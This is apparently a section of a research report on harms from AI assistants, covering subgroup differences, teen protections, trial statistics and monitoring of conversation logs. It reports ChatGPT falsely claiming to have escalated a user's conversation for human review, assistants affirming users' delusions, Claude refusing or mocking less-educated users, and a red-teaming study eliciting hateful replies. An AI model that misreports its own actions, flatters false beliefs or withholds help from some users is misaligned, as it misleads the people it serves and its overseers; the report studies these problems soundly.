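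Better advice may also make no difference to what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people decided how to divide a possible lottery prize of £97 between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some got no advice. People considered ChatGPT much more rational and trustworthy than the human advisors. Yet the average donations were £25.80 with ChatGPT, £28.30 with a human and £30.40 with no advice, and the differences were not statistically significant.

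The experiment doesn't rule out an effect from ChatGPT. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between ChatGPT and no advice runs from about £10 less to £1 more, so ChatGPT could have reduced donations by as much as a third. There is no correct amount to donate, so the experiment tests influence, not accuracy. One reason for the similar results may be that ChatGPT adapted to the person it was talking to. When the researchers asked it directly how to divide the money, it gave everything to the charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it suggested an average of £36.70, almost the same as the human advisors' £35.90.

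On factual questions, people may follow an assistant more readily than a person. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants relied on language models 83% of the time and on human advisors 65% of the time. If that difference held for health advice, an assistant would lead fewer people to act on unsafe advice only if it gave such advice less than 78% as often as a human advisor (65 / 83). People would also follow its good advice more often, which could easily matter more than the added harm from its unsafe advice.

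An assistant that helps users on average can also leave some of them worse off. Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant about a symptom, and 8% of them (80 people) then make a dangerous decision. Without the assistant, 900 of them would have searched the web or done nothing, and 10% of those (90 people) would have made a dangerous decision. The other 100 would have called a doctor, and 2% of those (2 people) would have made one. The assistant therefore reduces the total from 92 to 80. But if the 8% rate is the same for both groups, the number of dangerous decisions among people who would have called a doctor rises from 2 to 8.

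Assistants sometimes tell people to wait when they should go to hospital. Hua and colleagues cite an evaluation in which ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for medical questions, advised waiting 24 to 48 hours in more than half of the emergencies. That is worse than no advice for someone who would otherwise have gone straight to hospital.

Another problem with the objection is that the assistant could be improved. Hua and colleagues stopped all three models from giving self-care advice before asking any questions by adding a short instruction, which took almost no effort. An assistant could be better than a web search and still give dangerous advice that its developer could easily have prevented.

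## Whether harm differs between groups of users and between domains

An assistant that is fairly safe on average can still be dangerous for some people. A group may suffer more harm because the assistant gives its members worse answers, because the same answers are riskier for them, or because they use the assistant more. In the berry example, the assistant might make more mistakes when people ask in Tamil than in English. The same handful of berries would make a toddler sicker than an adult. Someone who forages every weekend will get more wrong answers than someone who asks once.

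These differences multiply. If members of a group ask twice as many questions as other people, each answer they get is 1.5 times as likely to be unsafe, and each unsafe answer is twice as likely to hurt them, they face 6 times the harm (2 × 1.5 × 2).

A subgroup difference means that the assistant's effect is larger in one group than in another. A group can be worse off even without such a difference. For example, people who were lonelier than others at the start may still be lonelier after a month with an assistant that affected everyone equally.

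### What makes a user vulnerable

Manzini and colleagues caution that vulnerability depends on context. Two invented users from *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) illustrate this. Aisha is 17 and has recently regained weight after anorexia. James is a single father of two who earns $18,000 a year from gig work and owes $3,500 on credit cards. Ordinary dieting advice could make Aisha seriously ill but probably wouldn't hurt James. Bad advice about an inheritance could hurt James, whereas Aisha has no savings to lose.

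A trait that protects one person can endanger another. The professionals who wrote these profiles were told to treat poor technical skills as a source of vulnerability. Aisha has good skills, but she is constantly online, and what she sees there makes her feel worse about her body.

A list of vulnerable groups, such as teenagers or people on low incomes, is therefore only a rough guide. Asking whether a person is vulnerable to a particular kind of answer at a particular time is more accurate, but even professionals disagree about which facts matter. For each of eight topics, Kempermann and colleagues had ten professionals rank 14 facts about a user by their importance for safe advice. Agreement, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was 0.84 for debt but only 0.15 for drinking, gambling and other risky habits.

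### Worse answers for some groups

Researchers can test whether a model gives some groups worse answers by asking it the same questions and changing only the description of the person asking. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short biographies before 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 did significantly worse on the misconception questions when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English. GPT-4's decline on the science questions was not significant.

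Claude also refused to answer almost 11% of the time when the user was a foreigner with little education, compared with 3.6% with no biography. The other two models did not refuse such users more often. When Claude refused less educated users, it was condescending or mocking 44% of the time, and it told one that the question contained "some mighty big scientific words".

These models are old, and the researchers acknowledge that their biographies were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the effect. Later results are mixed. *Who's Asking?* (2025) also found lower accuracy for users with a basic reading level, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers varied much less by user than those of the earlier Claude 3 Sonnet. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) found that models were equally willing to give career advice to users of any age, gender or nationality, and that their answers were similar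 in length but varied in tone.

Users seldom describe their background, but the way they write may reveal it. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compared the effects of stated identity and dialect on two small open models, which had to complete sentences about race, gender, religion and politics. The models refused more often when the user claimed to be Black. They hardly ever refused requests that imitated African American or Singaporean English, but their answers were more negative, particularly about politics and religion. How users reveal the same identity might therefore affect whether they get less help or less protection. However, the study used only one invented sentence for each dialect (one began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this"), and real speakers might get different results.

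The danger is greater when a user's illness affects what they ask for. In *Safer for Whom?*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) sent three open models 97 questions from an online pro-anorexia community, with and without biographies. High-risk answers were about twice as common without a biography, even though the questions often contained the community's slang. When the biography mentioned an eating disorder, safety scores rose by 10 to 14 points out of 100.

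Scores also varied with the user's race, gender and, most of all, body size. Wang and colleagues think the models may rely on the stereotype that eating disorders mainly affect thin white women, which would leave other people with less protection. That is plausible, but some extra caution with very thin users is justified because losing more weight is an immediate physical danger to them. The judge model also saw the users' biographies, so it may have graded similar answers differently depending on the user.

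### Toxic replies in different languages

A model can also avoid toxic output in one language but not in another. In *Toxicity Red-Teaming*, Hu, Hee and colleagues (2025) gave six models hateful statements in the languages of Singapore, including Singlish (a local form of English), and had each model write the next line of the conversation. The table shows how often that line was hateful.

| Model | English | Chinese | Malay | Singlish | Tamil |
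|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.09% | 0.37% |
| SEA-LION | 0.31% | 0.93% | 1.01% | 0.09% | 0.11% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.32% | 2.42% | 0.00% |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.35% | 1.59% | 1.90% | 0.69% | 3.96% |
| Mistral | 0.22% | 0.28% | 9.74% | 0.43% | 7.86% |
| SeaLLM | 2.89% | 7.46% | 1.20% | 8.82% | 14.64% |

The size of the gap between languages depends on the model. Mistral was about 36 times as likely to write something hateful in Tamil as in English, while GPT-4o mini hardly ever did so in any language. Developers had adapted both SeaLLM and SEA-LION to Southeast Asian languages, but SeaLLM had the worst result in the table and SEA-LION some of the best. But after the researchers showed SEA-LION two examples of hateful replies, its rate of such replies rose to 8.8% in English and 61.5% in Chinese.

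GPT-4o mini was both the judge and one of the models tested. If it recognises hate less reliably in Tamil than in English, the true gaps could be larger. The rates also come from deliberately hateful conversations, so they don't measure how often ordinary Tamil speakers would see such replies.

### The same answer, but a different risk

Kempermann and colleagues tested whether the same answer can be safe for one person and unsafe for another. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro general questions about health and money without saying who was asking. A judge model then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and again for particular users whose profiles it was given. The table shows the average ratings across the three models.

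| Domain | Generic user | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 5.0 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| Money | 4.9 | 5.6 | 4.6 | 3.0 |

On this scale, 5 means "safe" and 3 means "somewhat unsafe". One question was how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The answer recommended eating less, weighing oneself once or twice a week and measuring one's waist. This advice could trigger a relapse for Aisha. The answer advised people with a history of disordered eating to consult a professional, but only at the end.

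The financial example is weaker. The answer advised James to put his inheritance in a savings account while he decided what to do, and then to pay off expensive debts. Kempermann and colleagues object that his cards charge over 20% interest while savings earn about 4%. On $3,500, that difference of 16 percentage points costs about $47 a month, so a short delay would do little harm. They also worry that the jargon might keep him from acting at all, which could cost him more.

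The size of the gap in the table is uncertain, because the judge's instructions allowed it to score highly vulnerable users one point lower than its other rules implied. That could account for about half of the roughly two-point drop. The researchers also didn't check the judge's ratings against those of experts. But the basic claim hardly depends on the ratings, since a weight-loss plan is obviously more dangerous for someone recovering from anorexia.

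People can reduce the problem by saying more about themselves. Adding five facts about the user to the question raised ratings for the most vulnerable users from about 3 to almost 4. A gap of roughly one point remained between the ratings made with and without the full profile.

### Some people see more bad outputs

If one reply in 10,000 is abusive, someone who gets five replies a day will see an abusive one about every five and a half years, while someone who gets 200 a day will see one about every 50 days. Heavy users therefore face more risk even if the assistant treats all users alike and all are equally resilient.

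Concern is greatest for teenagers. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), 67% of 9- to 17-year-olds have used an AI chatbot, and 40% mentioned ChatGPT. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, an American group that advises families about technology. In an earlier press release, Common Sense Media (2025) said three in four teenagers used AI for companionship, which it defined broadly to include emotional support.

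These figures show that a bad output could reach many teenagers. But they count users rather than messages and include no comparable figures for adults, so they can't show that the average teenager sees more bad outputs than the average adult.

### The assessment of ChatGPT for Teens

In August 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections that it turns on for users it believes to be 13 to 17. The Youth AI Safety Institute ran more than 4,000 prompts on test accounts, about half before the launch and half after. In October, the institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT.

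The institute's main test of crisis support used 390 prompts about mental health. Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of them called for a referral, such as a crisis hotline or a doctor. After the launch, ChatGPT gave some kind of referral in 74% of these cases, down from 77% before it. That difference of about six prompts could easily be chance. The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, which is less likely to be chance. The share that encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. ChatGPT generally refused to give instructions for self-harm or disordered eating, and the institute's clinicians considered much of what it said in a crisis sound.

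OpenAI's underlying model may also have changed between the two rounds, as the institute acknowledges, so the differences may not be due to the new protections.

Testers also discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour on more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent's account, and no parent got an alert. Parents got four alerts about accounts that testers had used for weeks. The institute concluded that alerts depend more on a history of troubling conversations than on how serious any single conversation is.

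OpenAI disputed this, saying in ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) that most of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were active. It told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. The institute replied that some of its new accounts had been linked for longer, but didn't say how many. The older accounts had a longer history and had also been linked to a parent for longer, so we can't tell which mattered. A better test would be to link an account, use it for homework for a week, and then disclose a crisis.

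The two sides also disagree about age checks. Testers used accounts registered to 19-year-olds for seven days and said they were 13, but ChatGPT never switched to the teen version. According to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), OpenAI replied that its system deliberately uses several signals and can take up to two weeks, with weaker protections in the meantime. The test was therefore too short to show that the system never works, but two weeks is a long time for a 13-year-old to wait. OpenAI said that its own, larger data showed under-18s seeing hotlines more often, but this could also be because more teenagers were in crisis.

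The institute receives funding from the technology industry, and ABC News names OpenAI among the funders. That makes bias against the company less likely, but it doesn't settle the disputes about method.

The institute didn't give adult accounts the same mental health prompts, so the assessment doesn't show whether teenagers get worse answers than adults. It did compare accounts for 13- and 17-year-olds and found no noticeable difference in the answers, which is a problem if younger teenagers need simpler ones. For the same prompts and user ages, the average reading level of the answers rose from about eighth grade to about tenth grade after the launch, which is difficult for most 13-year-olds.

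### Why trials seldom find subgroup differences

Only a study of people can show whether an assistant actually harms one group more than another, and trials are usually far too small for this. Suppose that N people take part, half of them with each version of an assistant, and that we measure the effect in standard deviations. The standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is

√(2 / (N/2)) = 2/√N

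To compare the effect in two equally large groups, such as men and women, we must estimate it separately in each, with only N/4 people per version. The errors of the two estimates then combine:

√(2 / (N/4) + 2 / (N/4)) = 4/√N

The standard error of the estimated difference between subgroups is twice that of the main effect. Because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, detecting a subgroup difference as large as the main effect takes four times as many people, and detecting a difference half that size takes 16 times as many.

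The flattery trial found effects of about 0.2 standard deviations, which take about 780 people to detect reliably. Detecting whether the effect differs by 0.2 between two equally sized groups of users would take about 3,100 people, and detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about 12,500. The largest trial described so far had 3,160 participants. Flourish seemed to work equally well for all groups of students, but its trial had 486 participants and could reliably detect only a difference of about half a standard deviation.

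The most vulnerable people are usually a small minority, which makes a difference between groups even harder to detect. If they make up 10% of participants, detecting a difference of 0.2 between them and everyone else takes about 8,700 people. Researchers can reduce this number by recruiting a larger share of vulnerable people, but some trials exclude them for their own safety.

Comparing many groups creates the opposite problem, false findings. At the usual threshold, each comparison has a 5% chance of showing a difference where none exists. If researchers make 20 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false finding is

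1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The best protection against false positives is to choose one or two comparisons in advance and treat the others as ideas for the next study. A stricter significance threshold also helps, but it requires an even larger sample.

A result that is significant in only one of two groups also doesn't show that the groups differ. Suppose an assistant worsens women's mood by 0.25 standard deviations and men's by 0.15, each with a standard error of 0.10. Only the result for women is significant, but the difference between the two effects is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.14, so it could easily be due to chance.

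Tests of a model's outputs are much easier to enlarge than studies of harm to users, because researchers can send the model the same question with as many user biographies as they like. This is probably why there is far more evidence about whether answers differ between groups than about whether harm does.

### Comparing health, money, relationships and companionship

No study seems to have measured harm in all four domains in the same way. Doctors rate the safety of health advice, while companionship researchers ask people how lonely they are. So we can't say whether a 5% rate of unsafe medical answers is better or worse than a small fall in well-being among heavy users of companion chatbots.

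Kempermann and colleagues come closest to comparing harm between domains for health and money, where the ratings for highly vulnerable users were almost the same (2.9 and 3.0). But this similarity depends on how the scale equates different harms, such as serious injury and bankruptcy, which it treats as equally severe. Someone who would rather go bankrupt than lose a leg would consider the health advice more dangerous. Luettgau and colleagues asked the same follow-up questions of people who had discussed health, careers or relationships, so we can compare how often people followed advice in each domain. However, they didn't cover companionship, and a filter had removed the harmful replies.

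Even within one domain, an average can be misleading. In the assessment of ChatGPT for Teens, 77% of replies about suicide and self-harm named a hotline after the launch, compared with 58% for substance use, 32% for psychosis and 3% for depression. ChatGPT also gave a referral for 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which needed one.

Differences between groups may also depend on the subject. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that Claude refused to discuss subjects including female health, drugs and nuclear power with less educated users from Iran or Russia, though it answered the same questions for other users. A test of general knowledge that left out those subjects could have missed the refusals.

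### Does protecting vulnerable users require their data?

If safe advice depends on who is asking, an assistant seems to need sensitive facts about its users. The profiles by Kempermann and colleagues contain 14 facts, including income, debt, religion, ethnicity and health. A company that stored such facts could leak them, sell them or use them for advertising. The concern is realistic, since the Youth AI Safety Institute found that OpenAI trains its models on teenagers' conversations unless they or their parents opt out.

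Information about a user can make an assistant's answers better or worse. Answers were safer when a biography mentioned an eating disorder, but less accurate when it said the user had little education.

A program could guess which users are vulnerable instead of asking them, but it would make many mistakes. Suppose that 2% of users have an eating disorder, and the program correctly flags 90% of them but also flags 5% of everyone else. Out of 10,000 users, it would flag 180 people with an eating disorder and 490 without one, so nearly three in four of those flagged would not have one. Giving these people a gentler answer would do them little harm, but putting a permanent note in their account might harm them.

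The objection doesn't apply to testing, because evaluators can use invented people like Aisha and James. It is also a weak objection to an assistant that uses what someone says during a conversation and doesn't store it afterwards. People seem willing to share much of what matters. Kempermann and colleagues asked users which five facts they would be most likely to mention. For health questions, an average of 4.5 of these were also among the five that professionals considered most relevant.

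An assistant can protect some users without having personal data about them. It could have begun its answer about weight loss with the warning about eating disorders, and asked whether the warning applied to the user, before explaining how to eat less. This wouldn't help everyone with an eating disorder, since some may not think they are ill. Refusing all questions about weight would protect more of them, but it would deny useful advice to everyone else.

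Age is the hardest case because a 13-year-old who wants the adult version has a reason to lie. OpenAI therefore estimates age partly from what people talk about and when they use ChatGPT. Adults it mistakes for teenagers have to prove their age through an outside identity-checking company to get the adult version back. Protecting children this way means collecting more data about adults too.

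## Monitoring conversations after release

Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI failed to predict a large rise in replies that encouraged users to depend on the assistant. It measured the rise by checking real replies after the release. Tests will always miss some problems, so companies also need to monitor their assistants once the public is using them.

### From a log to a response

A log is a company's stored record of a conversation. Companies can monitor logs to summarize millions of conversations in a few statistics, or to identify individual users who may need help. A full pipeline has six steps, though companies may reorder or skip some.

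1. Choose the conversations. A random sample is enough to estimate how common a behaviour is, but finding every user in danger means scanning everything.
2. Remove identifying details. Names and addresses are fairly easy to delete. A long account of a custody dispute in a small town may identify someone without either.
3. Run a cheap classifier to discard conversations that are clearly irrelevant, such as requests to fix a spreadsheet.
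4. Have a judge model grade the remaining conversations against written criteria.
5. Have people read some of the flagged conversations, to check the judge or decide what to do.
6. Respond, for example by retraining the model, showing the user a hotline number, closing the account or calling the police.

Anthropic used most of these steps in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with its assistant, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded irrelevant conversations and those where the user had malicious aims. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on several scales from "none" to "severe" and described the behaviour it found. A program then grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarised each group without quoting anyone. The researchers worked from these summaries and did not read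 users' conversations without permission.

Summarizing conversations in groups protects users' privacy well, but nobody can use a group summary to help a person in that group. A company that wants to help individuals has to keep each flag linked to an account, so it can't remove every identifying detail.

### What the logs leave out

A log normally contains both sides of the conversation, the time of each message, the model's version and any thumbs-up or thumbs-down from the user. It doesn't show whether the user believed a reply or acted on it, unless they mention this later in the chat. It also doesn't show how the user was doing before the first message or after the last one, so researchers can't tell from the log whether someone who stopped writing recovered, switched to another assistant or died.

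Sharma and colleagues looked for more direct evidence of outcomes in users' own remarks about what they had done. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that a user had adopted a false belief with the assistant's encouragement. Some of these users had ended relationships, moved home or confronted supposed conspirators, and most still held the belief. In 0.018% of conversations, users seemed to have acted in ways that didn't reflect their own values. Many had sent a message the assistant wrote for them, often to a partner or relative, and regretted it.

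The researchers think these figures are probably lower bounds, because people who regret taking advice may never return to say so. That is a good reason to expect undercounting, but false alarms by the judge could inflate the figures.

Users' ratings don't make up for the missing information. Among Claude conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions got more thumbs-ups than average. This isn't surprising, since users may be delighted with a reply that confirms their delusions.

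A company can also have the relevant logs and not search them for signs of harm. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a period when OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress, so the company didn't see how many disturbing conversations there were.

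### Microsoft's case for measuring behaviour

In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft argue that companies should monitor what the assistant does rather than try to detect harm in the logs. Psychological harm depends on the user and can build up gradually, so there is often no single reply to label as harmful. The assistant's behaviour is visible in the text, and it is the part of the conversation that the developer can change. A detector that examines only the assistant's replies also needs less of what users wrote, though a reply such as "I'm sorry your husband hit you" still reveals a good deal about the user.

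The team chose eight behaviours.

| Behaviour | What counts |
|---|---|
| Claiming consciousness | The assistant attributes awareness, experiences or a wish to go on existing to itself |
| Claiming human experience | It describes a childhood, family, career or other personal history as its own |
| Claiming a body | It describes itself as having a body, a location or senses |
| Claiming emotions | It professes real feelings, beyond ordinary politeness |
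| Reinforcing attachment | It asks the user to stay or return for its own emotional sake |
| Encouraging replacement of people | It presents itself as better than human relationships, or a substitute for them |
| Promising unconditional agreement | It undertakes to support the user's beliefs or decisions whatever the evidence |
| Encouraging privacy violations | It helps the user spy on someone or expose their private information |

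To collect many examples of each behaviour for training a detector, the researchers had one language model write messages designed to provoke the behaviours and several other models reply. This produced 47,062 usable replies. A judge model then labelled nearly every reply for all eight behaviours, voting three times on each. Only 2.7% of the labels were positive.

The best detector has two stages. The first converts a reply into a list of 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning, then uses a simple statistical formula to estimate how likely each behaviour is. This costs very little. The researchers set the threshold low enough to catch at least 90% of true cases in a set of human-labelled examples, which also produces many false alarms. In the second stage, an expensive judge model examines only the suspected cases, and the detector flags a case if the judge model also detects the behaviour.

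The researchers tested the detector on replies that a person had labelled. Averaged over the eight behaviours, its precision (the share of flags that were right) was 0.86 and its recall (the share of true cases it caught) was 0.76. The judge on its own had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.78. Adding the first stage saved 73% of the judge's work, and the detector missed only slightly more cases than the judge alone. These figures are fairly rough because the test used about 190 replies, one person did all the labelling, and some of the behaviours hardly occurred.

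The first stage saves more judgements when the behaviours are rare. The researchers also ran the detector on 10,066 replies from WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Checking each reply for eight behaviours would take about 80,500 judgements, and the first stage reduced this by 97.1%, to about 2,300.

The paper reports that on WildChat, the two-stage detector flagged 1.5% of replies and the judge alone flagged 0.4%. These figures are inconsistent, because the detector flags a reply only when the judge agrees, so it should flag no more replies than the judge does. The two figures may have been swapped.

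Role-play was also hard to judge. In posted Replika conversations, the judge flagged 26.7% of the chatbot's replies as claiming to have a body. Most of these replies contained stage directions, such as a hug between asterisks. The researchers had left role-play out of the training data, and they aren't sure whether the judge was right to flag it.

Akpinar and colleagues want companies to track how flags accumulate rather than treat a single flag as evidence of harm. They tested this on 705 of the *DelusionEval* conversations from people who reported psychological harm. After a reply showed one of the behaviours, the next reply was between 3.6 and 7.3 times as likely as an average reply to show it again. This supports looking at whole conversations, but it doesn't show that one bad reply leads to another, because the same clustering would appear if some conversations were much worse than others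 throughout.

### Is the link to harm real?

The approach assumes that the eight behaviours contribute to harm. Akpinar and colleagues chose them because each could plausibly lead to psychological harm, and they say the most important next step is to compare measurements of these behaviours with what happens to users.

The evidence so far gives little support to the assumption that fewer flags mean users are better off. In the four-week British trial by Kirk and colleagues, models that simulated emotions and claimed lived experience made people more attached to them, but had no measurable effect on emotional health. A developer could therefore halve the number of flags for "claiming emotions" and leave its users no better off. Such models might still affect the emotional health of a small group of vulnerable people, or take longer than a month to have an effect.

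Choosing behaviours partly because a detector can recognise them from one reply also risks leaving out serious harms. The list has no category for threats, dangerous advice or confirming a delusion. An assistant could praise a user for noticing that aircraft were stealing their thoughts without being flagged in any of the eight categories. If developers are judged by the flags, they will have more reason to stop an assistant from saying "I missed you" than to stop that praise.

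In logs, it is better to measure the assistant's behaviour than harm to users. A company can check whether a reply claimed to have had a childhood. Labelling replies as harmful would mean guessing about people the company knows little about, and nobody could correct the guesses. Some behaviours, such as helping someone read their partner's messages, are also worth preventing whether or not they harm the user.

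OpenAI uses judge models to review millions of conversations for bad replies and to record the apparent effect on the user, based on complaints and changes of tone. Users did not seem to notice some of the problems the models found. This method can reveal annoyance or distress during the chat, but not what happened afterwards.

### Why most flags can be wrong

In ordinary use, probably fewer than 86% of flags would be right. The precision of 0.86 comes from a test in which the researchers deliberately included many positive examples, and precision falls when the behaviour is rarer.

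Suppose that one message in 1,000 shows a behaviour, and that a detector catches 76% of those messages and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 messages, we would get:

| | Shows the behaviour | Doesn't show it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 76 | 999 | 1,075 |
| Not flagged | 24 | 98,901 | 98,925 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 76 of the 1,075 flags, or about 7%, are correct. The detector wrongly flags only a small share of harmless messages, but these messages are so common that false flags far outnumber correct ones.

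The 1% false-flag rate is an assumption, and the rate for Microsoft's detector is probably lower. The detector flagged each behaviour in at most 0.2% of WildChat replies, so its false-flag rate for each behaviour there can't have been much above 0.2%. At that rate, with the same recall, about 28% of flags would be correct.

Even when most flags are wrong, we can recover the true rate of the behaviour, because we know how the errors arise:

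share flagged = recall × true rate + false-flag rate × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging gives

true rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (recall − false-flag rate)

In the example, this is (0.01075 − 0.01) / (0.76 − 0.01), or 0.001, which is the one in 1,000 we started with.

This method works only if we know the false-flag rate very accurately. If we believed the rate was 0.9% when it was really 1%, we would estimate the behaviour at 2.3 per 1,000, more than twice the true figure. If we believed it was 1.1%, the estimate would be negative.

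It is safer to have people check a random sample of the flags. Then

true rate = share flagged × share of flags that are right / recall

If reviewers read 1,000 flagged messages and find that 71 were flagged correctly, the estimate is again about one in 1,000, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.2 per 1,000 if we know the recall exactly. Recall is harder to measure in real use because someone has to find cases that the detector missed. In this example, a reviewer would have to read about 4,100 unflagged messages to find one.

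Comparing one week with another is easier, since a constant false-flag rate cancels out. If the behaviour became twice as common, the share of messages flagged would rise only from 1.075% to 1.15%. Across millions of messages, that rise would be too large to be due to chance, but it could come from a change in what people talk about. For example, a popular new film might lead more users to write romantic dialogue, which the detector could wrongly flag as the assistant expressing its own feelings.

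### What companies have reported

OpenAI acknowledged this problem when it published its estimates of distress among ChatGPT users in October 2025. It compared the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The table shows OpenAI's estimates and the most common severe categories from Anthropic's study.

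| Company | What it looked for | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% of weekly users, 0.01% of messages |
| OpenAI | Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% of weekly users |
| OpenAI | Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05% of messages |
| OpenAI | Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% of weekly users, 0.03% of messages |
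| Anthropic | Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% of conversations |
| Anthropic | Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | About 0.33% of conversations |

Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users. On that basis, about 560,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million showed explicit signs of suicidal planning. These figures estimate how many distressed people use ChatGPT, and they don't show that ChatGPT made anyone worse. We can't add them up because the same person can appear in more than one category.

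OpenAI got these numbers by applying detailed written guides to real conversations, but it didn't publish the recall or false-flag rate of its method. It warned that the estimates might change materially as its methods improved. For psychosis and mania, the share of messages is 0.01%, so a false-flag rate of 0.01% would double it.

The weekly figure also doesn't show how many users have signs of suicidal planning over a year. The yearly share could be anywhere from 0.15%, if the same people show signs every week, to nearly 8%, if different people do each week.

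OpenAI also reported that a model update had reduced the share of replies falling short of its guidelines, by about 65% in conversations about mental health or suicide and 80% in those about emotional reliance. It didn't report how common these replies were in real use before the update, so we can't tell how many remained.

Anthropic's 0.076% and OpenAI's 0.07% measure different things, so their similarity is a coincidence. OpenAI counted users who showed symptoms, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which the assistant did something that could mislead the user, such as confirming a delusion or inventing information. They were studying what they call disempowerment, in which an assistant leads someone to believe falsehoods, make judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their own values. They mostly rated the potential for disempowerment, because one can seldom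 tell a person's values from a log.

The judge rated the potential as moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on health, and under 1% of those on software, which made up about 40% of all conversations. An overall rate can therefore fall just because more programmers sign up. A company that wants to know whether its assistant is getting safer should compare rates within each subject.

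The assistants most often distorted reality by agreeing emphatically with what the user already believed, and they rarely invented things outright. In most cases the distortion grew during the conversation, as users asked for confirmation, got it and built on it.

The judge's accuracy is less certain than it seems. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe). A judge that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of the human unless the human chose "severe". The first classifier also missed about a tenth of the conversations with a moderate or severe rating, which would make the reported rates slightly too low.

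Sharma and colleagues found that moderate and severe ratings became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. This part of the study used only conversations on which users had given feedback. The researchers don't claim to know the cause of the increase. The kind of person who gives feedback may have changed, or users may have come to trust the assistant with more personal matters.

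More recent figures are mostly about enforcement. OpenAI referred more than 200 cases to the police in the third quarter of 2026, as Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. We can't tell whether that is a lot without figures for earlier quarters or for how many cases reviewers considered, and it isn't clear how many of the referrals were justified. OpenAI plans to publish regular safety reports from early 2027, and it would be useful if they included the share of flags that reviewers upheld.

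### What happens to a flag

How many false flags a company can tolerate depends on what it does when a conversation is flagged. In the example above, there are about 13 wrong flags for every right one. Showing a hotline number to 13 people who don't need it does little harm, but sending the police to 13 homes by mistake could do a lot of harm.

Most responses therefore have to be automatic and mild. By October 2025, OpenAI was moving sensitive conversations to safer models and suggesting breaks during long sessions. It has since added safety summaries, short notes about earlier signs of risk that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. OpenAI reported that, in tests with GPT-5.5 Instant, the summaries improved safe responses by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistake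 in a summary could carry over into a user's later conversations, and the user may not know it is there.

When ChatGPT users seem to be planning to hurt someone else, a small team of people reviews their conversations and can ban their accounts, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*. OpenAI says its classifiers sometimes underestimate how serious a conversation is, in which case the reviewers may never see it.

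Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to search through millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up. One woman, whom the story calls Sarah, felt as if she read people's diaries for a living. The volume of messages may explain why such a team would fall behind. If people sent ChatGPT a billion messages a day and 0.05% contained signs of suicidal thoughts, the team would have 500,000 such messages to read daily. At one minute each, that would take more than 1,000 people working eight-hour days, not counting time spent on messages flagged by mistake.

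Allan Brooks's case shows that a report can lead to no action even when the user makes it himself. In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Brooks that the fate of the world depended on discoveries he had made. He had no history of mental illness, according to Fortune (2025), and it took him about three weeks to stop believing this, with help from Google's Gemini. OpenAI's logs would not include his exchanges with Gemini.

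Brooks later gave his transcripts, more than a million words, to Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) reports that when Brooks told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know about its behaviour, ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the conversation, and later claimed to have marked it for human review as "a high-severity incident". Neither claim was true. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't start a human review or tell whether an automatic system has flagged a conversation.

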